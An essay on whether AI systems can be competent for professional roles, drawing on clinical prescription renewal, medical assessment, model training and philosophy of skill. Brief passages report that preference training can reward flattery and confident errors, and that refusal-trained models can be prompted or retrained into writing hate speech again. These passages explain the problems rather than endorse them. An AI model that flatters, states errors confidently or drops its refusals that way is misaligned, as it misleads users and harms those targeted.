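# Competence for a Role in AI Systems and in People

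## What it takes to be competent for a role

Competence for a role is the ability to do what a position such as nurse, judge or accountant demands. People acquire it over years by studying, practising under supervision and joining a profession, and they bring to all of this a moral upbringing that began in childhood. AI systems now do much of the same work, from drafting contracts to answering patients' questions, without any such history. Philosophers, sociologists, medical educators and regulators disagree about whether "competent" means the same thing for a piece of software as it does for a nurse.

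### Tasks, roles and abilities

A task is a bounded piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as converting a dose or adding up a column of figures. A role is a position with duties, limits of authority and people to whom its holder owes something. A role includes many tasks, but also ongoing duties that are not tasks, such as a judge's duty to stay impartial.

Performance is what a person or system does on a given occasion, while competence is the underlying ability that explains good performance and supports predictions about new cases. A student's lucky guess at the right drug gives no reason to expect a right answer tomorrow, and an excellent doctor's miss at the end of a night shift gives only a weak reason to expect another. Role competence is the ability to meet the duties of a role reliably, under the role's actual working conditions and within its limits.

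For AI systems, the usual word is "capability", meaning what a system would reliably succeed at if someone assigned it the task. Holding a role takes more than this, because a good part of it is seeing what needs doing when nobody has asked. But usage varies. In *A Case for Competent AI Systems*, Karlapalem (2023) uses "capability" for what a system ought to deliver and "competency" for what it does successfully. He gives the example of a man who could avoid doors perfectly well but walked into a closed glass door at a motel one night because he did not see it. The definition of role competence mentions conditions because an ability is not much use to people if it fails in the conditions where they need it.

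Philosophers have a parallel debate about what it is to know how to do something. Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, builds on the work of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and defines know-how as an ability to do well in an activity, guided by an understanding of what doing well takes. Intellectualists hold that know-how is purely a state of the intellect, for instance knowledge of certain facts, while anti-intellectualists hold that it is simply practical ability. Löwenstein thinks both camps mistake a necessary part of know-how for the whole. He doesn't object to everyday talk of machines "knowing how" to do things, but he leaves open whether they have genuine know-how. A long record of success would be nearly all the evidence needed for know-how if understanding did not have to guide the activity, but on his definition one also has to ask what produced the success.

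### The clinician who renews a prescription

Renewing repeat prescriptions looks like one of the most routine jobs in medicine. When a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, asks for another ninety days' supply, the clinician's tasks are to confirm who the patient is, match the drug and dose to the record, check for interactions with other medicines and send the order to the pharmacy.

Suppose she sees that the last blood test is eighteen months old and that the patient has lost a lot of weight since. The request is in order, but it no longer fits the patient. She might refuse it, allow thirty days and order a test, or refer the patient to a colleague who knows more about thyroids. She has to explain the decision to someone who only wanted a refill. If she gets it wrong, the patient can complain, the licensing board can ask for her reasons, and she will have to make amends. This last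 part is answerability, which means being someone who can give reasons, take blame and put things right. A list of the tasks would leave out most of what happened after she opened the record.

The question became practical in January 2026, when Utah let a company called Doctronic use an AI system to renew certain prescriptions. The dispute that followed produced two written accounts of what a renewal involves. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a body of doctors and physician assistants that advises the state on licensing, asked for the programme to be suspended. In its view, every refill requires a fresh assessment, in which a practitioner looks for side effects and new interactions, makes sure that the medicine still works, and adjusts the dose if necessary. Without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

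In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce's licensing division (DOPL) and AI policy office (OAIP) set out much the same work in the form of a specification. The system must verify the medicine, screen for side effects, analyse interactions, confirm allergies and evaluate whether the treatment still works. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, looks complex or contains conflicting information.

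The two lists overlap more than the dispute suggests. The state's list includes more than tasks: its ban on controlled substances is a limit of authority, and its rule for handing cases over is meant to capture what a clinician does when she refers a patient. But the Board counts adjusting the dose as part of renewing a prescription, and the system has no power to adjust anything, so it has to hand those cases over.

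Noticing is harder to write down. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes medical researchers who point out that public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. This is a serious objection to the current programme, but not to AI systems in general. A company could connect its system to the records, and a clinician without them would be at nearly the same disadvantage, though she could telephone the laboratory.

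Answerability is a separate difficulty. When a doctor errs, the same researchers argue, responsibility runs to a named person, a licence, a board and an insurer. When the automated system errs, responsibility runs through the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. The company carries malpractice insurance and patients keep their legal remedies, so somebody may well pay compensation. It is less clear whether anybody will answer for the decision by explaining why it was made for that patient.

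The early figures don't show which of the two accounts is right. Nonalgorithmic, citing Doctronic's data, reports that the system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. The company puts the system's agreement with doctors at 97%, but state reviewers were still checking that figure in the autumn. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the system on safety grounds. Without knowing how many renewals they reviewed, we can't tell whether 13 is a lot. An agreement rate also measures only whether the system renewed when a doctor would have, not how it explains a refusal or who answers for a mistake.

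An AI system should be compared with the people who now do the work, not with an ideal clinician who works alone. In Britain, repeat prescriptions make up three quarters of all the drugs that clinicians prescribe, and receptionists do much of the work of handling them. According to *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies*, a plan for research on receptionists in general practice, they use tacit knowledge, which people can't easily put into words, to bridge the gap between the official procedure and what actually happens. There is some evidence that they regard themselves as accountable to patients for this work. *Repeat prescribing of medications*, a study of risk in primary care, likewise treats repeat prescribing as something that clinicians, administrators and patients have to do together. The protocol cites an error rate of 4.9% for repeat prescriptions,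 which an AI system might beat.

### How professions define and test competence

People in medicine have thought harder than those in most professions about what practitioners must be able to do. *Defining and Assessing Professional Competence* (Epstein and Hundert, 2002) defines competence for doctors very broadly, as "the habitual and judicious use" of communication, knowledge, technical skill, clinical reasoning, emotion, values and reflection in everyday practice, for the benefit of the patient and the wider community.

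Competence must be "habitual", so a doctor who performs well only when watched doesn't qualify, and "judicious", so a doctor with every skill must also know when to use each one. Having the separate skills and knowledge doesn't guarantee being able to combine them. Epstein and Hundert give the example of a student who can take a history, suture well, name the parts of the gallbladder and draw the chemistry of bilirubin, but may still fail to diagnose and manage a patient with gallstones.

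They also treat competence as a relation between a person's ability, a task and a setting, rather than as a set of attributes a doctor has. They compare two 52-year-old patients with similar symptoms. One is a well-insured business executive with chest pain, and the other is homeless, uninsured and gets her care in episodes at a city clinic. Looking after the second takes different skills, so a doctor can be competent to care for one and not the other.

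Epstein and Hundert's definition has a drawback for comparing people with AI. It includes emotion and values and rests competence on a foundation of "moral development", so anyone who accepts it unchanged has partly ruled out software before examining any. They were writing about doctors in 2002 and had no reason to separate what competence is from how people acquire it.

The best-known scheme for testing competence comes from Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*. Miller thought that medical schools tested what students knew and neglected how they would behave with a patient, as Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller’s pyramid in medical education*, explain. He arranged assessment as a pyramid with four levels. In the case of the thyroid patient they look like this:

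1. Knows: the candidate can state that levothyroxine requires blood tests. A multiple-choice paper is enough to find out.
2. Knows how: given a written case with an old test result and a recent loss of weight, the candidate can work out what to do. Essays and problem-solving exercises suit this level.
3. Shows how: the candidate handles the request with a standardised patient, an actor who plays the same case for every examinee.
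4. Does: the clinician handles it properly on an ordinary working day, with forty other requests waiting and no examiner in the room.

Confidence in the tests declines towards the top of Miller's pyramid. Epstein and Hundert found that multiple-choice exams give very consistent results, but that examiners may need up to 27 acted cases to measure interpersonal skills reliably. They also found that acted cases measure clinical ethics poorly, and that few validated methods exist for the top level. Miller held that no single method could fully assess medical practice, according to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), which proposes adding the doctor's sense of being a doctor to the pyramid.

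A licence nevertheless lets the public infer a good deal. In the United States, only licensed professionals may prescribe, and they first go through years of training and tests (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). A patient who sees a doctor's certificate concludes that the doctor can handle her illness, even though it was probably not on the examination. She also concludes that the doctor will ask for help when needed, keep a confidence and turn up. The examination sampled only a few hundred items. The validity of a score is how far it supports conclusions like these.

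Some evidence supports the inference. In research that Epstein and Hundert review, higher scores on Canadian licensing examinations were associated with more appropriate prescribing, screening and referral afterwards. But they also report that certified family doctors in Florida were nearly twice as likely to be sued as uncertified ones, and that higher standardised test scores have been associated with less empathy and tolerance. Lawsuits are a crude measure, since they depend on which patients a doctor takes on. Still, scores alone cannot establish everything that the public assumes a licence shows.

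Supervised training provides much of the remaining evidence of competence. Over several years a trainee meets cases that no examiner chose, including dull and awkward ones, and her supervisors can see what she does when she is unsure. At some point one of them lets her do a piece of work with less supervision, a decision medical educators call entrustment. The decision applies to cases the supervisor will not see, which is why *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) treats it as an extension of Miller's pyramid. The system is flawed because few assessments involve observing trainees in real situations. But a new doctor's examination score adds to this training history, and readers of the score rely on the history whether or not they think about it.

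### How a large language model gets its abilities

The AI systems that now do professional work are mostly large language models or agents built on them. A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in roughly three stages.

The first is text prediction. Developers gather an enormous body of books, web pages and computer code and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty,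 and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A model can only do well on sentences like "Her potassium had risen, so the doctor stopped the …" if its parameters encode something that works like pharmacology.

A model at this stage continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers next train it on instructions paired with good answers, many of them written by people, including some specialists. Then human raters, or another model that applies written principles, compare two answers and pick the better one. In a common version of the method, a separate model learns to predict these preferences and scores answers accordingly, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weakness of this method is that raters reward what looks right to them, which can include flattery and confident errors.

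The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose result a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or software that must pass a set of tests. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers now also train models this way on long tasks that involve using software tools. Where no automatic check exists, they often have another model grade the work against a rubric.

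After training, a model's parameters usually stay fixed. Its output then depends on those parameters and on the text it is given, such as instructions, a patient's record or notes from earlier sessions. A mistake made one day doesn't change how the model works the next unless somebody records the mistake in that text or trains the model again.

Several parts of a clinician's education have counterparts in model training. Text prediction corresponds to reading, but covers far more text than any student could read. The second stage corresponds to worked examples and marked answers, and the third to problem sets and simulations. These are the methods used for Miller's lower three levels. The top level has only a limited counterpart. Some developers train models on records of real conversations, but the model was not responsible for the patient in those conversations and faced no consequences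 if the answer was wrong.

Other parts of what makes a person competent have no counterpart in the model. It had no childhood and has no body. It never spent years as a junior member of a team, with a senior colleague who supervised it from case to case and decided when to leave it alone with a patient. The model does get some of this second-hand, because it has trained on a great deal of what people have written down about their cases, their complaints and their arguments about ethics. Much of the dispute is about how much this second-hand experience is worth.

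### The question and five answers

Can an AI system without this history be competent for a role in the sense in which a nurse or a judge is, or can it only be good at many of the tasks? Five views compete:

- Competence is reliable success, so a system that meets the demands of the work across the cases that come up is competent, however it got there.
- Competence comes from lived experience, through which a person moves from following rules to seeing what a situation calls for, as in the stages of skill that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described.
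- Competence depends on belonging to a community, because some of what a practitioner knows is the property of a group and people pick it up only by taking part in the group's life.
- Competence requires moral understanding, meaning a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, and correct verdicts without that grasp fall short.
- Competence is something that a candidate shows through supervised practice and licensing, a path that some recent proposals would open to AI systems as well.

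## The view that competence is reliable success

The simplest of the five views is that competence is reliable success, however the ability arose. People who hold this view can still care about training, because training causes competence and is evidence of it. But a patient who could see how her doctor had done with ten thousand similar patients would have much less reason to ask about his degree.

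We already accept many routes to the same skill. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology I*, a survey of how philosophers relate skill to knowledge, reports a list of them by the philosopher Imogen Dickie, which includes inborn talent, mindless repetition, unreflective imitation, hypnosis and reflection from first principles. Dickie drew it up for another purpose, to argue that skill comes before knowledge, but it is awkward for anybody who wants to build one particular route into the definition of competence. Someone who taught himself bookkeeping from library books, and whose accounts are always right, is a competent bookkeeper. (Philosophers push the idea to its limit with Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a man who comes into being by chance and has no past at all.)

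There is also a practical argument for this view. Suppose an AI system renewed prescriptions with fewer dangerous mistakes than the doctors and receptionists who do it now. Rejecting it because it never went to medical school would mean accepting extra injuries for the sake of the right background. A critic can answer that a clinician owes her patients more than avoiding mistakes, which is surely true. But the critic then has to say what else she owes them and why providing it requires a particular history.

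### Sosa's archer

The view has to exclude success by luck, which is common. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gave the best-known account of the difference between succeeding by luck and succeeding by skill. In his example, which Pavese retells, an archer aims at a bullseye. She might be a poor shot whose arrow is carried to the target by a lucky gust. Or she might be a good shot whose arrow is blown off course by one gust and back by another. She hits the bullseye in both cases, but not because of her skill, even though she shot skilfully in the second. Sosa calls a performance "apt" when it succeeds because of the performer's skill, and he defines knowledge as apt belief.

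Sosa holds that competence is a disposition to succeed. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under the right conditions, as a glass tends to break if someone drops it. Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts. In driving, the first is an inner ability, seated in the driver's brain and body, which she keeps even when she is asleep or drunk. The second is her condition, since she has to be awake and sober to use the ability. The third is her situation, such as a dry road with enough light to see by. A good driver on black ice still has her inner ability and may be in perfect condition, but she can't drive safely there.

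For a language model, the trained parameters are the closest match to the inner ability. The model's condition would be something like the instructions and settings it runs under, and its situation would include the records it can see and the kinds of request it receives. This comparison is loose, but it helps explain why people disagree about whether a system "can" renew prescriptions. Often one person is talking about what the model could do with a full record, and the other about what it does with the record it has.

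Sosa's account leaves open how often a competent performer has to succeed, and there may be no single answer. Pavese points out that a very successful baseball player may hit a home run only one time in nine. That success rate would be unacceptable in a pharmacy. Pavese and Bob Beddor propose that a skilful performance must succeed in a high enough proportion of nearby possibilities (situations slightly different from the actual one), and that the proportion required depends on the task.

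### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, bring this way of thinking to AI. They start from what they take to be the working assumption of most researchers: a model can do something if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does it. The background conditions for a language model include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking each next token. A failure with one prompt therefore doesn't prove inability. They compare it to an invented expert called Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and doesn't lose that ability when the light in the room is bad. (Psychologists who compare animals with people separate competence from performance for the same reason.)

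But a model can reliably give the right output without doing the task. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their analysis, a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for that explanation. The word implies no will, effort or awareness, and they say their analysis does not depend on whether this is really trying.

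They also offer a two-part test for it. If a model is trying to add, its answer should change when someone changes 23 to 24, and stay the same when someone replaces "what is 23 + 34?" with "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model that a user has told to say 57 fails, because it will also say 57 when asked to add 24 and 34. A model can pass the test and still get sums wrong, in which case it is trying to add but isn't very good at it.

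The same test works for prescriptions. When a system assesses the thyroid patient's request, adding a large weight loss to her record should change its decision, but listing her medicines in a different order should not. A system that approves every thyroid refill would fail the first half of the test, however often its approvals happened to be right.

This analysis explains some otherwise puzzling facts about AI training. Developers train models to refuse to write hate speech, yet a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training can often get them to write it again. Harding and Sharadin's explanation is that refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries and barely changes what it could do. Asking a model to reason step by step instead raises the chance that it succeeds when it tries.

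The conditional has a weakness that philosophers know from the human case. Someone might dance well except when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous. Harding and Sharadin discuss this, along with an imaginary model whose refusal training worked so well that nothing could get it to try. They suggest repairs, but roles raise a simpler problem, which is that someone can succeed reliably when she tries and still not try often enough. Imagine a nurse who checks allergies correctly 98% of the time when she checks, but who checks for only 80% of her patients. Only about 78% of her patients get a proper check, and nobody on the ward would call her competent. Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring how often a model tries when the question is what it will do in practice. Anyone who defends reliable success as an account of *role* competence should insist on that measurement, since failing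 to try is one of the main ways people are bad at their jobs.

### How the conditions change the score

Some invented figures show how much depends on the situation. Suppose a system handles 98% of ordinary renewals correctly. Where the record contradicts the request, it handles 70% correctly, and passing a case to a doctor counts as correct if a doctor ought to see it. In a clinic where 5% of requests are of the contradictory kind, its overall score is

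0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%.

In a clinic with older and sicker patients, where the share is 30%, the score is

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 70% = 89.6%.

The same system gets 34 of every thousand renewals wrong in the first clinic and 104 in the second, where 90 of the errors are among the contradictory records.

A doctor who is slightly less careful than the system with routine work, getting 95% of it right, but who gets 90% of the contradictory cases right would score about 94.8% in the first clinic and 93.5% in the second. The system does better than her in the first clinic but worse in the second, and they score the same when about 13% of the records contradict the request. Which of them is more competent at renewing prescriptions therefore depends on the clinic. Epstein and Hundert made a similar point about a doctor who can look after an insured executive but not a homeless patient.

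This is compatible with the view that competence is reliable success. It means that "competent" is short for "competent under particular conditions", and that a test should resemble the conditions the system will work in. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. If most of the reviews it will sort are of romantic comedies, a good test contains many reviews of romantic comedies.

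Resemblance isn't enough, though, when hard cases are rare. A representative sample of a hundred renewals from the first clinic would contain about five contradictory records. A system that gets only 70% of such cases right has a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of getting all five right, so a regulator could easily conclude that it handles them reliably. An overall percentage also counts all mistakes equally, although refusing a harmless refill means the patient has to make a phone call, while approving a harmful one might put her in hospital.

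### Luck and shortcuts

The most common objection to the view is that a system could succeed reliably but in the wrong way, and so not be competent. The view can easily rule out pure luck, because lucky success isn't reliable. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It could in principle produce a perfect medical opinion, but nobody should expect it to do so again.

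Shortcuts are a harder case because they can produce long runs of success. Kevin might have seen all the test vases before, with their labels. Or he might be separating shabby vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. This has happened with real models. Harding and Sharadin describe a study by McCoy and colleagues, who examined BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. BERT's scores came largely from three simple rules about the form of the sentences, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. Another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

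Defenders of the view have a good answer, which is that shortcuts fail in nearby cases. Kevin's method fails when someone hands him a well-kept forgery. He was reliable at sorting that collection but not at detecting forgeries, so the objection hasn't shown that someone can be reliable at a task without being competent at it. BERT's critics showed that it was unreliable by writing new cases and testing it on them, without having to ask how it had learned.

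The answer's scope depends on which cases count as nearby. For Harding and Sharadin, that depends on the place of work. Kevin has the ability he needs to work for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has seen before, even if he lacks that ability in general. This seems right for a task with a fixed set of inputs, but it is too lenient for most roles. No clinic, for example, can promise that every patient will resemble an earlier one. Anyone who applies the view to roles should therefore require success over a much wider range of cases.

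A tester also has to guess which changes would expose the shortcut, and for some abilities the test of "trying" hardly works. In translation, almost any change to the text ought to change the output, so there is little to hold constant. No such test could detect a shortcut that never failed. Harding and Sharadin accept part of this consequence. They grant that if Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. But they also think that researchers may sometimes have to look inside a model to find out what it is doing. Someone who holds strictly to reliable success would reply that if a system succeeds in every case it could meet, nothing else inside it could matter to its competence. This reply is hard to refute with an example, because it already covers any example in which the hidden difference affects the results.

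### Experts, authorities and instruments

If reliability is enough for competence, a very reliable system would seem to be an expert, and people would have good reason to believe it. Philosophers discuss this second idea as epistemic authority. Roughly, a source is an authority for you on a subject if it is in a much better position than you are and can help you get at the truth. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks that some AI systems qualify. Some definitions require an authority to have beliefs, but Lange would rather give up those definitions than the intuition that AI systems already serve as authorities, which he finds compelling. An opponent could just as well keep the requirement of belief and reject that intuition.

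Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, do roughly that for expertise. They work in virtue epistemology, the same tradition as Sosa, and argue that an expert needs a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that they don't display. High accuracy doesn't make up for the lack of either. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from an institute of biomedical ethics in Zurich, they allow AI at most a "weak authority" in certain contexts. They place genuine expertise in the human and the machine together. When a person successfully makes a system part of her thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority.

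The hybrid proposal suits a radiologist who uses software to check her reading of a scan. It fits less well when the human contributes little. Pavese describes someone who answers maths problems correctly by looking them up on a reliable phone app. She isn't skilled at maths, and it would be odd to say that she and the phone jointly understand it. If a system did as well alone as it did with a doctor, defenders of reliable success would ask what the doctor's understanding added. Ferrario and colleagues would presumably answer that understanding distinguishes expertise from accuracy, which is the claim in dispute.

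Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects a different step, the analogy between doctors and large models. Some philosophers treat both as "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts, because patients can't follow most of their doctors' reasoning and nobody can fully follow a large model's. In a talk on the same theme, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau objects to describing such systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". The two kinds of opacity do differ. A colleague can question a doctor about her reasoning in terms they share, and as Lange notes, this makes it possible to reconstruct much of it. With many AI systems there is less to reconstruct.

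Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has misread the analogy, which was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. That doesn't require AI to be an expert. They add that AI is a new kind of case, which could be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert." Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, starts from instruments and similarly argues that systems that learn blur the line between instrument and agent, even if they lack strong agency.

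The reply is plausible, but it supports the reliability view less than it may seem to. I can defer to a thermometer about the temperature without thinking it competent at anything. Competence requires more than being worth believing, and a system could be worth believing on many subjects and still be unfit for a role. So winning the argument about authority doesn't establish the reliability view of competence.

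A related dispute concerns whether reliability is enough for trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sets out the widely held view that scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust each other, and that only agents who can be held to account are fit to be trusted. An opaque model is not such an agent. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, without trusting it, because trustworthy researchers have tested how reliable it is. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, goes further and argues that a sound record of past success can justify trusting a system that nobody can explain. The AlphaFold2 argument seems safer, but it still requires people to answer for the tests.

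### When to defer to a reliable system

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that if a system is more reliable than the doctor who uses it, its output should replace her own reasons about the case instead of being weighed alongside them. The argument for this view is that the system has the better track record. In the first clinic, the imaginary system is right 96.6% of the time and the doctor about 94.8%. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, her accuracy stays at the lower figure.

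But she is better than the system at contradictory records. If she leaves the ordinary renewals to it and decides the others herself, the score rises to 97.6% in the first clinic and 95.6% in the second. In each clinic, this is better than either of them does alone. The track-record argument is sound, but it has to be applied to the kind of case being decided, and an overall score is a poor guide to performance on one kind of case.

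Lange rejects preemptionism for other reasons. An impressive record can make a system look infallible, so that users assume it has already considered whatever they know. A doctor who sets her own reasoning aside may get only a verdict in return, without reasons. He also writes that AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning, but this is no longer true of language models that print their reasoning and can say that they are unsure. Visible reasoning may help less than hoped, since *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links it to a tendency to credit a system with superior knowledge and defer to it. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) also worry, in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, that using opaque systems in high-stakes cases undermines doctors' knowledge, even though the systems are often very accurate.

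Lange proposes instead that the user treat the output as one strong reason among others. The user should defer to it unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or she has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. In practice this is closer to preemptionism than Lange's description suggests, because outside these four exceptions she should defer whatever her own reasons are. The exceptions are sensible, however. For example, a clinician may see that the thyroid patient has lost weight when nobody has entered it in the record, and the system probably didn't consider that.

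He also hopes that doctors who keep reasoning for themselves will keep their skills. The calculation above depends on this, since the doctor gets 90% of the contradictory cases right only if she stays in practice. It also depends on someone being able to identify the contradictory records before deciding what to do with them. The system may get 30% of these cases wrong because it fails to detect the contradictions, and if so, it won't pass those cases to the doctor.

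## The view that competence comes from lived experience

The doctor in that calculation did better than the system when the record contradicted the request. Perhaps she has lived through many such cases, a few of which went badly, and now notices contradictions without looking for them. On the view that competence comes from lived experience, facts and rules make a learner only partly competent, and the rest comes from handling real cases and caring how they turn out.

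The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, developed the best-known version of this view. Benner (2009) writes in *Using the Dreyfus model of skill acquisition* that they based their model of how people acquire skills on chess players, Air Force pilots, and army tank drivers and commanders.

### From following rules to seeing what to do

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) illustrates the stages mainly with driving and chess. A novice driver applies rules to features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as the number on the speedometer. If the rule is to change into second gear when the needle reaches 10, he does so even on a hill, and the car stalls. He may badly want to succeed, but he doesn't feel responsible for the decision, because he was only following the rule.

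An advanced beginner has done enough real driving to notice things that nobody can define for him, such as the sound of an engine under strain. His teacher can now give him maxims like "change down when the engine is straining", which would be useless to someone who couldn't hear the strain. He still decides by applying instructions and is still fairly detached.

By the competent stage, the learner recognises so many things that might matter that he can't attend to them all. He copes by choosing a plan, which determines what he attends to and what he ignores. For example, a driver leaving a motorway on a curved exit attends to his speed and forgets about the gears. He considers the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, decides that he is going too fast, and then decides whether to ease off the accelerator, take his foot off it or brake. No one can write rules that match a plan to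 every situation, because there are too many kinds of situation to name. So the learner has to choose without knowing whether he is right, which is frightening, and afterwards he is relieved or shaken by the result.

On a wet curve, a proficient driver feels that he is going too fast. He doesn't have to choose a plan, and he has to think only about how to respond. Dreyfus explains that there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of responding to it, so a learner needs less experience to see the problem immediately than to respond immediately.

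An expert driver takes his foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without comparing alternatives. He can do this because he tells situations apart much more finely than a proficient driver does. Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position. He also describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

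Later versions of the model have a sixth stage, mastery, for people who want to go beyond ordinary expertise. Rousse and Scapini write in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026) that masters deliberately experiment to widen their range of intuitive responses, and that they adapt when the tools of their trade change.

### Why the competent stage comes half-way

In ordinary speech, a competent nurse is one you would trust with a patient, but in the Dreyfus model she is at the middle stage of skill, still working out what to do and often anxious about it. Dreyfus thinks people who stay with the safety of rules never move past this stage.

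Dreyfus attributes progress beyond the competent stage to emotion. A beginner who fails can blame the rules, but a competent learner chose the plan herself, so she feels the failure as her own. He thinks these feelings strengthen the ways of seeing that worked and weaken those that didn't, until she no longer needs her rules. In his account, she has to take responsibility for her choices and replay them in her mind, letting the mistakes sink in rather than analysing them. Enthusiasm and the fear of looking foolish don't have the same effect.

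Dreyfus argues that a beginner's keenness is only motivation. It makes her work harder, but it can't teach her which choices were good because it isn't attached to a choice of her own. This is his reply to the objection that his view is backwards, since we want beginners to be keen and surgeons to be calm.

This plausibly describes how many people learn, but Dreyfus makes the stronger claim that learning requires it. He bases much of that claim on one body of research, Patricia Benner's studies of nurses at each stage. Benner found that trainees who avoided emotional involvement stopped developing and eventually burned out.

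### Benner's nurses

Benner contrasted novice nurses with experienced ones. A novice checks a patient's temperature and blood pressure against set thresholds and gives medicines at the scheduled times. An experienced nurse notices changes in the patient's breathing, colour or mood, and often realises the patient is getting worse before the monitors show it.

Gordon (1985), the anthropologist on Benner's project, describes how the study worked in *Expertise, formalism, and change in American nursing practice*. Between 1979 and 1981 the team interviewed nurses whom contacts in several hospitals had identified as experts, in groups of four to six. Each nurse told a story about a time she felt she had made a significant difference to a patient. The researchers recorded the stories and interpreted them to identify the skills involved. They also compared new graduates with the experienced nurses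 who were teaching them.

Collecting nurses' stories, as Benner's team did, is a good way to learn what skilled nursing is like for the nurse. It is a poor test of the Dreyfus model, because the team used the model to interpret the stories and worked with Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus on the interpretation. The nurses also chose which stories to tell, and they counted as experts because colleagues said so. *Three Views on Expertise* (Gobet, 2017) distinguishes expertise based on reputation from expertise based on measured performance, and Benner's nurses had the first kind. *Benner and expertise in nursing* (1995) criticizes her work as a retreat into tradition and authority. A later study, *From beginner to expert* (1992), combined group interviews of 105 intensive-care nurses in eight hospitals with close observation of some of them, but it also aimed to elaborate the model rather than test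 it.

Benner's scheme is awkward to use as a standard for roles. *Novice to Expert Nursing Theorist*, a textbook chapter on her work, places new graduates at the advanced beginner stage and nurses with one to two years of practice at the competent stage. Hospitals therefore employ nurses before they reach even the middle stage. If hospitals are right to do so, intuition from long experience can't be a minimum requirement for the role. A defender can reply that new nurses are safe because experienced colleagues work beside them.

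Gordon studied two surgical units where turnover was so high that one nurse, Diane, found herself the oldest registered nurse on duty at 33. After a year and a half, she was also one of the longest-serving on her unit. Gordon attributes the units' heavy use of care plans, written standards and job descriptions partly to this inexperience, since the documents made up for practical knowledge that the staff didn't yet have. The units ran fairly smoothly, so her study shows that written rules can do a lot to support inexperienced staff. But she thinks that such documents, though suited to beginners, are much worse at developing or even recognising expertise. Her subject was how nurses understood their work, so we can't tell whether patients did worse than they would have on a more experienced ward.

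### Whether experts stop thinking

Gobet, a psychologist, agrees with the Dreyfuses that experts rely on intuition and often can't explain it, but he disagrees with them about what intuition is. In the theory he favours, a chess player stores "chunks", which are groups of pieces that often occur together. Each chunk takes about eight seconds to learn, and some grow into templates, which have slots for the details that vary. With practice, the player links these patterns to actions, such as putting a rook on an open line. When he recognises a pattern, the linked action comes to mind, and he experiences this as intuition. He still has to look ahead, but people can examine only about ten positions a minute, so he uses the patterns to pick the few lines worth examining.

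The two sides argued most bitterly about looking ahead. Gobet accused the brothers of denying that experts look ahead, despite evidence published in 1946 by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess players to think aloud. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a caricature. They say experts act without deliberating when things are going normally but deliberate when they are unsure, and a chess master may work through a series of moves and then judge the resulting position by intuition. They also argue that calculation can't be crucial, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

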